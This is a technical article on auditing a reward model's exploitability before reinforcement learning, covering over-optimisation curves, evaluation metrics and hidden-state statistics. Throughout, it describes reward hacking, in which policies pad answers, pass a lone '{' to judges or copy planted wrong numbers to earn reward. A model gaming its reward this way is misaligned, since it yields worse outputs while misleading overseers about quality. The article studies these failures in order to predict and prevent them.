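# Auditing a reward model's exploitability from its internal representations before reinforcement learning

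## Reward models, policies and how one exploits the other

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or good prose. People, or in some versions another AI model, compare pairs of responses, and a network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model being trained, called the policy, then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

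The score a policy trains on, called the proxy reward, is only a stand-in for the quality people care about. The gold reward is a better measure of that quality, such as careful human judgment or a check against the correct answer. A response with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward is an exploit. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy reward through exploits, for instance by padding its answers because long answers score well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) traces the problem to compression. A single number has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, so responses of very different quality can get the same score.

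An exploitability audit looks for such weaknesses before the policy is trained. An auditor with the reward model's weights can examine the internal activations that produce each score as well as the score itself.

### How a reward model turns text into a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one that the annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

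P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives, that amounts to minimising this loss over the pairs:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and the added amount could differ from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A raw score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparing the average scores of two reward models does not show which is more lenient.

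To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a linear layer, the reward head, that outputs one number. The rest of the network, called the backbone, has from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). It processes the prompt and response and computes the final hidden state h at the last token, typically a vector of a few thousand numbers. The reward head is a weight vector w of the same length, and the score is r = w·h + b, where b is a constant.

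As a made-up example, suppose h has three coordinates that track correctness, clarity and length, in that order, with w = (1, 0.5, 0.5) and b = 0. Real coordinates rarely have such clear meanings.

| Response | h | Score w·h |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | (2, 1, 1) | 3.0 |
| B: weaker and longer | (1, 1, 2) | 2.5 |
| C: B with a lot of padding | (1, 1, 6) | 4.5 |

The annotator chose A over B. The gap is 0.5, so the reward model assigns a 62% probability to that choice, and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. A gradient step on this pair moves w in the direction h_A − h_B = (1, 0, −1), which raises the weight on correctness and lowers the weight on length. But if annotators chose the longer response in most other pairs, the gradients from those pairs outweigh this one and length keeps its positive weight. Response C then scores well above A, although no annotator would choose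 it.

The reward model's backbone contributes to the problem because it comes from a model that learned to represent many properties of text, most of them irrelevant to preference. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) points out that the reward model can inherit and amplify these irrelevant properties.

### Training a policy against the score

Once the reward model is ready, the policy trains in a loop. In each iteration, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

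Developers often add a charge for drifting from the starting policy. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: sample responses from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how much more probable each one has become, and average. With π for the trained policy and π₀ for the starting one, training then maximises

average score − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the price of drift. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reason for the charge, which is that a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

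At the exact optimum of this objective, each response's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. Suppose the starting policy produces A a hundred times as often as C, but C scores 1.5 higher. With β = 0.5, the odds shift towards C by a factor of e³, about 20, so A remains five times as common. With β = 0.1, they shift by a factor of e¹⁵, about 3.3 million, and C almost entirely replaces A. A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, but *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes that this is of little relevance to image models, which give every image some probability. Language models likewise give some probability to almost any string.

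The penalty is a weak safeguard. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that it controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty also does not correct the reward model's flaws. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and points to recent large training runs that dropped it.

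Best-of-n draws n responses from the starting policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. It requires no training, which makes it a low-compute stand-in for reinforcement learning. Its KL from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL under natural logarithms) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Earlier work treated this formula as the exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that it is an upper bound.

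Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them. Each response's advantage, which sets how strongly the update favours it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This division cancels the overall scale of the scores, so doubling w would make no difference unless the scores were weighed against a KL penalty.

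Group normalisation also gives rare successes a large advantage. For yes-or-no rewards in groups of eight, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives the advantage of a rewarded response as √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that earns the reward. A response gets 2.47 if it is the only one rewarded in its group and 0.35 if it is one of seven. On a hard prompt, where genuine attempts mostly fail, an exploit can easily be the only rewarded response.

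### Judges that return a verdict

The graders in those experiments were LLM judges, which are language models that read a response, often next to a reference answer, and write a verdict such as "correct" or "A is better". These judges have their own exploits, such as a lone "{", which some of them accept as the correct answer to a mathematics problem.

A judge has no reward head, but if it answers at once, there is a close substitute for w. The layer that predicts the next token has one weight vector per token, and the difference between the vectors for the two possible verdicts can be used instead. If the judge writes out its reasoning first, the verdict depends on the sampled text, and the hidden state at the verdict reflects only that sample. The judge's reward is also coarser because it only accepts or rejects a response, while a scalar reward model ranks exploits by score. The natural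 quantity to measure is therefore the judge's false-positive rate, the share of cases in which it accepts a given wrong response pattern as correct.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer immediately, using both to train policies for creative writing. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on a fixed test set, but the immediate-answer judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, so accuracy looks like a poor guide to exploitability. The gold judge also answered immediately, and may have been biased towards policies trained with similar judges. When a different judge compared the resulting stories, the policies from immediate-answer judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

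### Over-optimisation

The standard measurements of reward hacking come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of data points the researchers needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

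Proxy reward kept climbing. Gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. Over-optimisation is the stage after the peak, when proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward with two formulas:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later loss (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty above). The best-of-n formula, chosen after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the starting policy.

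With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of d(1 − 0.1d). Its slope, 1 − 0.2d, reaches zero at d = 5, where the gain peaks at 2.5, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 10. If the proxy reward equals d, which is roughly the shape Gao and colleagues saw at larger distances, the proxy gain is 5 at the peak, twice the real one, and 10 at d = 10, where the policy is no better than the initial one. The proxy curve keeps rising at the same rate after gold reward starts to fall, so the peak can't be found from the proxy curve alone. Under the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward declines more gradually, and the gain vanishes at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance instead of twice.

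Gao and colleagues trace the two coefficients to different causes. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select for noise. Gold reward would then rise more slowly than proxy reward, at half the rate if gold reward and noise had equal variance, but it would never fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the preference pairs but stop being better at lengths the pairs didn't cover. β shrank smoothly as the reward models got larger.

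They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so KL cannot be used to compare the two methods. The KL penalty acted like early stopping, in that the policy stopped sooner on the same curve of gold reward against KL. They warned that the penalty result might depend on their training settings.

Later work still finds that gold reward rises and then falls, but it has filled in or revised the details. The 2022 experiments found no clean law for how gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one, in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K) for M comparisons and a KL budget of K. Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, then tested the dependence on M using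 a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of noise, the formula explained at least 97% of the variation in peak gold reward. It implies that more data adds little, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about a tenth and the largest useful KL budget by about 2.3 nats. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not involve training a policy.

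The effect of policy size now looks less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. When Raychev and colleagues trained policies against a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320. The results do not strictly conflict, because training steps do not measure KL, but they give no reason to assume that a reward model will resist exploitation by a large policy for as long as it did by a small one. In a separate sweep with a judge that answered without reasoning first, the weakest of five drift penalties gave the highest gold rating, so a heavy penalty can also reduce real improvement.

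Over-optimisation can also begin very early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which proxy reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was still below 0.01. Many GRPO programs log KL per token, and if this one did, the total over a response of a few hundred tokens would be closer to 2 nats. Even so, it seems unlikely that anyone could name a KL that is safe for every reward model. Gao and colleagues had already cautioned that a small, targeted change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour.

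Drawing any of these curves requires a gold measure and an optimisation run, but the audit has to come before the main run. At that point the auditor has w and can compute h for any text. The head's weights, w, show which directions in h raise the score. The hidden states show how far a new response lies from the preference data, and whether good and bad responses have nearly the same h, in which case no choice of w could separate them. An exploit's exposure, the rate at which the policy samples it and earns a reward for it, also depends on the policy, so h and w alone do not determine it. The question for the audit is whether h and w, read before the policy is trained, can forecast how soon gold reward will start to fall and which exploits will be responsible.

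## What the audit has to predict and how to test a prediction

An auditor could try to predict how exploitable a reward model is compared with others, on which prompts the policy will exploit it, which exploit the policy will use, and how much training that will take. A signal that ranks reward models correctly may not predict which exploit the policy will use, so each prediction needs its own outcome data and its own score.

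| Prediction | Outcome data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which reward model is more exploitable | One optimisation run per reward model, with gold reward tracked throughout | Rank correlation |
| Which prompts or kinds of response | Proxy and gold reward on each prompt, before and after training | AUROC |
| Which exploit | Frequency of each listed exploit at regular checkpoints | Top-1 hit rate, AUROC |
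| How much training | Step or KL at which exploitation passes a threshold, over repeated runs | Error in the median, coverage of a time window |

### Comparing reward models

To rank reward models, the auditor needs a number for how badly optimisation against each one went. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, proposed one for best-of-n. They took 14 reward models used for mathematics and fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to the gold and proxy scores. This gives a gold curve f and a proxy curve g, both functions of x, the square root of the KL from the starting policy. The degree of over-optimisation is the area between the curves divided by the area under the gold curve:

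γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where k is the largest distance tested. For the earlier example curves, f(x) = x(1 − 0.1x) and g(x) = x, γ is 0.5 when the test stops at the gold peak (k = 5) and 2 when it continues to k = 10. A fair comparison therefore needs the same k for every reward model.

Kim and colleagues scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, or over 500,000 responses per reward model. The resulting γ explained more than 70% of the variation in how well policies did at mathematics after training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), so a best-of-n measurement can help predict the outcome of reinforcement learning.

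Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared trained policies instead. They divided the gold reward gained by training on the proxy by the gold reward gained by training on the gold measure. A ratio of 1 means the proxy did no harm, and a negative ratio means the policy ended up worse than it started. A ratio near zero could mean either that the reward model gave the policy nothing to learn from or that the policy improved and then lost its gains through exploits. Tracking gold reward throughout the run distinguishes these cases.

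With one number per reward model, the auditor can use Spearman's rank correlation to compare the predicted order of the models with the actual order. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

### Locating the weak prompts

A reward model can be sound on arithmetic but easy to exploit on creative writing. To test a prediction about which prompts will be exploited, the auditor scores several responses to each prompt from before and after training, using both the proxy and the gold measure. The auditor then marks the prompts on which proxy reward rose while gold reward fell. The same method works for predictions about kinds of response, such as those above a certain length or those whose final hidden states fall in a certain region.

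The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited prompt had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three exploited prompts had predicted risks of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two unexploited prompts had 0.5 and 0.2. The exploited prompt has the higher risk in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

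Where a reward model will be exploited looks harder to predict under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Wen and colleagues compared the reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts with the policy's success on mathematics, and found a rank correlation of 0.61 for best-of-n but only 0.15 for PPO. For code, the correlations were 0.72 for best-of-n and 0.53 for PPO. They suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, where a single policy learns from all of them.

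### Naming the exploit

A prediction about exploits requires a list of candidates and a detector for each. Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns as candidates. Every 10 training steps, their policy answered 100 problems twice, and they counted the wrong outputs that matched a pattern and that the judge still approved. A pattern counted as exploited once its share of outputs was at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. Measuring the rise from the start keeps the judge's ordinary errors out of the count.

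The top-1 hit rate is the share of runs in which the predicted pattern was the first to cross that line. A random guess among 14 patterns would be right 7% of the time. An AUROC over all run-pattern pairs is an easier test, because most patterns never become common and a signal can score well just by ranking those low. One baseline in the same experiments had an AUROC of 0.937 but correctly predicted the first exploit in only 6 of 12 runs. If the policy finds an exploit that was not on the list, the auditor should count that as a miss.

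### Predicting the onset

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes, and found that repeated runs of the same training recipe began to hack at different steps. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks, and predicts a distribution of onsets for each recipe. Its simulator learns how hacking spreads from prompt to prompt from a few smaller runs, using the policy's behaviour but not its activations. On eight new recipes with ten runs each, the simulator's prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, so a single run is weak evidence of when hacking will begin.

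An auditor can also give a window that should contain the onset in 90% of runs, and count how often it does. The window's width also matters, because a wide enough window would contain every onset. Pinball loss, another of the scores that Deng and colleagues used, evaluates the prediction of a single percentile. Suppose the auditor predicts that only 20% of runs will reach onset before step 100. An onset at step 150 then gives a loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, while an onset at step 50 gives a loss of 0.8 × 50 = 40. The larger penalty for early onsets suits an audit, where a false assurance of safety does the most damage.

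With a learned reward model, the point at which gold reward has fallen 10% below its maximum is an easier event to time than the peak, because gold reward changes little near the peak. On the same example curve, it stays within 4% of its maximum from x = 4 to x = 6, or from 16 to 36 nats of KL, so a little noise can move the apparent peak anywhere in that range.

### Forecasting, detection and accuracy

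A prediction is a forecast only if the auditor records it before training starts. The record should specify the signal (which layer, which texts, which statistic), the training settings, how the outcome is defined and the prediction itself. Otherwise the prediction can too easily succeed by chance. An auditor who computes five statistics at each of 40 layers has 200 candidate signals, and about 10 of them will look significant at the 5% level even if none predicts the outcome. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, including time windows for ten of the runs.

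Detecting reward hacking during training is a different task from auditing before it, since a detector can examine the responses the policy has learned to give. In a small GRPO experiment, a researcher trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic and planted a bug in the answer checker so that it also accepted the number obtained by reading every minus sign as a plus. The policy never found this loophole by itself. The researcher then printed the wrong number in the prompt as a previous attempt, showed an example of copying it and made the problems longer. Within about five training steps, the policy was copying the number every time.

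A linear probe on the policy's activations separated hacked from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.998. But a string check that compared the answer with the number in the prompt caught every hack, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the policy had written anything, the probe's AUROC was only 0.565. With a stricter checker that required written steps, the hack never appeared, so there were no hacks for the probe to detect.

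The experiment used one small model and single runs. It also probed the policy, whereas an audit before training would probe the reward model. Probes may be more useful for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. Still, a signal from hidden states should outperform simple measures of the text, such as its length, before anyone concludes that it provides information that isn't apparent from the text.

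A method that reshapes a reward model's hidden states may raise the model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs. That improvement may be useful, but it does not by itself show whether the policy will exploit the reward model less.

### Accuracy and validation loss as baselines

Held-out accuracy and validation loss (the training loss computed on pairs kept out of training) take almost no effort to measure, so an internal signal is worth measuring only if it predicts something they don't.

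Validation loss predicted over-optimisation poorly in the one direct comparison. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models of 44 million parameters, mainly to combine them. They shared the same data and settings and differed only in random seed, which changed the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the data. An appendix shows each model's validation loss and its gold reward under best-of-n, up to n = 12,500. The model with the highest loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did. Five models with small differences in loss cannot show that validation loss is useless in general, but they do show that models with nearly identical losses can differ in exploitability. Since the data and settings were the same, the cause must lie in the learned weights, so an internal signal could in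 principle detect it.

Accuracy is more informative, at least for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of four responses. Scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor ones, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they derived from a different base model than the policy. The paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later fall in gold reward, so its results are better evidence of how useful a reward model can be than of how exploitable it is.

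Wen and colleagues found a similar gap between best-of-n and PPO. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and used each in turn as the gold measure for the others. Accuracy had a rank correlation with the policy's success of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results.

In other experiments too, the most accurate reward model was often not the best one to train on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that this happens even when accuracy is measured on the policy's own responses, partly because a reward model also has to give those responses clearly different scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed test set but gave nearly the same reward to every response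 in a group, and a 1.7-billion-parameter judge trained the better policy. Among the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested, accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance (AUROC 0.379).

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of training depends heavily on which preference pairs are used to measure it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes GRPO runs with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on a purpose-built benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the gain in gold reward, and that accuracy on prompts from the training run predicted the gain much better. For judges that write out their reasoning, *R-Align*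 (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and results after training, compared with 0.95 for a score that also checks the reasoning. However, the judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, a range too narrow to distinguish them well.

Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building a test set for mathematics. The original RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one from an early version of GPT-4, and accuracy on such pairs explained 1% to 3% of the variation in γ. The human solutions were about half as long as the machine-written ones, so a reward model could separate the two without checking the mathematics. Comparing three correct responses with three wrong ones, drawn from a range of models, explained 84% to 94% of the variation. That range is probably optimistic, because the best of the 16 designs was picked using the same 14 reward models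 it was scored on. The designs that tracked γ most closely were not the best at predicting results after PPO.

Predicting exploitability better than RewardBench accuracy does is only weak evidence that an internal signal is useful. A fair baseline uses several responses per prompt, from several models, on prompts like those in the planned training run.

### Input-perturbation tests

Another baseline is to change the input in ways that should not matter and check whether the reward model's preferences change. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks, to RewardBench pairs and tested seven reward models with a reward head and three generative ones. In the mathematics pairs, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut accuracy from over 95% to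 as low as 73%. Of the seven models with a reward head, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model with a penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. It was less accurate than a standard reward model on unaltered chat pairs, at 90.5% against 93.6%, but the changes lowered its accuracy by only 7.9 percentage points, compared with 15.3 for the standard model. They then used each reward model to select responses by best-of-64 and fine-tuned a policy on the selected responses. An LLM judge preferred the outputs obtained with the more robust reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. The perturbation test was therefore a better guide than ordinary accuracy to which reward model would produce better outputs, although the comparison covered only one pair of reward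 models and involved no reinforcement learning.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a statistical test. For each preference pair, it computes the reward model's confidence in the chosen response (its Bradley-Terry probability) before and after a perturbation. If the perturbation had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often the result is as extreme as the real one. It also reports an effect size, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation.

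A test of 26 reward models applied ten perturbations to chat pairs, five to the prompts and five to the responses, and 80.7% of the models lost confidence significantly under at least one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking, did so under six.

To test whether measured risk matters for training, Zang and colleagues picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models. They used each one to train two policies with PPO, one under normal conditions and one with perturbed prompts and responses, and asked GPT-4o which policy gave better answers. The policy from perturbed training won less often when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881.

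That figure overstates how well the test would rank an ordinary set of reward models, because the selection left out the middling cases. A test that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each at random would already reach a correlation of about 0.76 in magnitude. The outcome also measures how much perturbations harm training rather than exploitation, and the audit had measured sensitivity to the same kinds of perturbation. Even so, the test needs only scores, so a method that reads hidden states should have to outperform it.

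### How many reward models a test needs

Collecting outcome data takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Many experiments therefore compare only a handful of reward models, and a high correlation across so few can easily arise by chance.

Spearman's correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a reward model's predicted and actual ranks and n is the number of reward models. Eight reward models can be ranked in 40,320 orders, and a signal with no predictive value is equally likely to produce any of them. Just under 5% of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.74 or at most −0.74, so a correlation must be at least that strong to be significant at the 5% level.

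| Reward models | Smallest significant rank correlation (5%, two-sided) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

A correlation that is barely significant with eight reward models is still imprecise, because its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.95. If a signal's true correlation is 0.6, about what Wen and colleagues found for accuracy under PPO, a test with eight reward models will detect it only about three times in ten. Detecting it eight times in ten takes around 20 reward models. Showing that a signal beats a baseline is harder still, since with eight reward models chance could easily produce a gap between correlations of 0.85 and 0.6.

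The same arithmetic applies to training recipes. Across Deng and colleagues' eight recipes, their simulator had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual onsets, which is above the threshold. Estimates from five real runs per recipe fell below it, at 0.67.

Splitting the data more finely adds little evidence when the resulting data points aren't independent. Wen and colleagues had 90 pairings of proxy and gold reward models, but these came from only ten models. Lyu and colleagues had 462 combinations of run and pattern, from 33 runs that shared three starting policies. To avoid treating patterns from the same run as independent, Lyu and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole runs.

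Best-of-n makes it easier to test 20 or more reward models, because an auditor can generate the responses and score them with the gold measure once, then have every reward model score the same set. If a signal passes this test, the auditor still needs to check it on a smaller number of reinforcement learning runs, because accuracy tracked best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

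## Measuring the spread and collapse of final hidden states

Statistics of the final hidden states are the internal signals that take the least compute to test this way. The auditor runs a fixed set of prompt-response pairs through the reward model once, stores h for each pair, and computes the statistics from the stored values.

### Norm, effective rank and pair distance

A score depends on both the length and the direction of h. Leaving out the constant b,

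r = w·h = |w| |h| cos θ

where |h| is the norm, or length, of the hidden state and θ is the angle between h and w. Suppose that |w| = 1 and that two responses both have a cosine of 0.1 with w. If their norms are 100 and 150, they score 10 and 15. The reward model then gives the second response a 99.3% chance of being preferred, although both point equally far towards what the head rewards. Norm dispersion is the variance of |h| over the set of texts.

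Effective rank measures how many directions the hidden states occupy. The auditor stacks the hidden states of N texts into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the data extend along a set of perpendicular directions. With p_j for the share of the total that belongs to the j-th singular value,

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2, because one direction dominates.

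The scores of the chosen and rejected responses can differ by at most |w| times the distance between their final hidden states, |h_chosen − h_rejected|. With |w| = 1 and a distance of 0.1, the reward model can give the chosen response at most a 52.5% chance of being preferred, whichever way w points.

### Norm dispersion and the sum-to-zero penalty

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim for any of these measurements: that excessive variation in the norms of final hidden states is the main source of over-optimisation. The Bradley-Terry loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between two scores even when their order is already right, and one way to widen it is to increase the norm of h.

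However, they use "over-optimisation" to mean that a reward model gets more accurate on the kind of data it trained on and less accurate on unseen data. Their definition doesn't involve a policy, whereas Gao and colleagues used the word to mean that a policy's gold reward falls while its proxy reward rises. The loss of accuracy on unseen data may well contribute to that fall, but it is a different outcome.

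The experiments used a gold reward model to label pairs of responses to 51,200 prompts. Hong and colleagues then built four test sets, according to whether the prompts were new and whether the responses came from models that had written none of the training data. Their remedy for dispersion is a batch-wise sum-to-zero penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows as the total of all scores in a batch moves away from zero. These are the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reward model:

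| Test set | Prompts | Models that wrote the responses | Standard loss | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | Same | Same | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Prompt-disjoint | New | Same | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| Response-disjoint | Same | New | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| Mutual-disjoint | New | New | 0.587 | 0.611 |

The first row shows accuracy. The others show Kendall's τ, the share of response pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

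The penalty acts on the batch's total score, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain because it depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. Scores of 10 and 15 give the same loss as scores of −2.5 and 2.5, but the second pair adds nothing to the total. If its cosines are −0.1 and 0.1, the second pair needs norms of only 25. A batch's total could also reach zero if one pair's scores were far above zero and another's far below, but batches are random, so the penalty stays small over time only if the two scores in each pair nearly cancel.

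The gains are modest. On the mutual-disjoint set, the penalty raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from about 79.4% to 80.5%, which recovers a fifth of the accuracy the reward model lost when the responses to new prompts came from unfamiliar models. The gain in τ was less than 0.001 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.014 and 0.022 for two Llama models.

In the same experiments, a loss that Hong and colleagues expected to increase dispersion did worse than the standard one in every test, as their account of the main source predicts. But a loss that normalised the scores to remove the norm from the prediction did worst of all. If dispersion were simply harmful, that loss should have helped. Hong and colleagues conclude that the norm carries useful information and that training should restrain it gently.

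They also applied the penalty to an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty. At the strongest setting, accuracy on the hard pairs, where the differences are subtle, rose from 47.8% to 55.7%. Accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% and 70.0%). The trade-off may still be worthwhile, since in the RM-Bench paper, accuracy on hard pairs correlated best with the performance of trained policies and accuracy on easy pairs hardly correlated with it at all.

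The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the standard loss had an effective rank of 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench. The one trained with the penalty had 33.5 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues interpret the standard model's increase as a sign of overfitting, in which the hidden states for training data lie along few directions and those for new text extend into others. The two models have nearly the same effective rank on RM-Bench, so an auditor would need the training data to tell them apart by this measure. The standard model was a checkpoint published by another team, so the penalty may not be the only difference between the two.

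### Effects on the policy

Hong and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against each of two 3-billion-parameter reward models, one with the penalty and one without. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Proxy reward rose in both runs. Gold reward kept rising with the penalised reward model but levelled off in the second half of training with the standard one. Hong and colleagues suggest that the standard model gives poor guidance at high rewards, where norms tend to be large.

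The policies for the 8-billion-parameter reward models were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a reference model's, and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers.

| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

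The paper's abstract describes the last step as a 7% increase in win rate, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 0.6 percentage points, or about five of the benchmark's 805 prompts. The 40% cut in length is much larger, but the policy trained on the standard reward model did not write longer answers than the starting policy. The result shows that the penalised reward model favoured shorter answers, but it does not show whether the penalty would have stopped a policy from padding them.

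### Dispersion as a forecast

Large norms could plausibly lead to exploits, because responses with large norms can gain the most from a bias that the reward model learned on ordinary ones. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) shows that when a reward model with a reward head trains on a pair of responses, the change in another response's score depends on the inner products between its hidden state and those of the pair. In the earlier example, B had h = (1, 1, 2) and its padded version C had h = (1, 1, 6). If an annotator prefers B to A, which had h = (2, 1, 1), a gradient step moves w in the direction (−1, 0, 1). C's score then rises five times as much as B's, although C was never in the training data.

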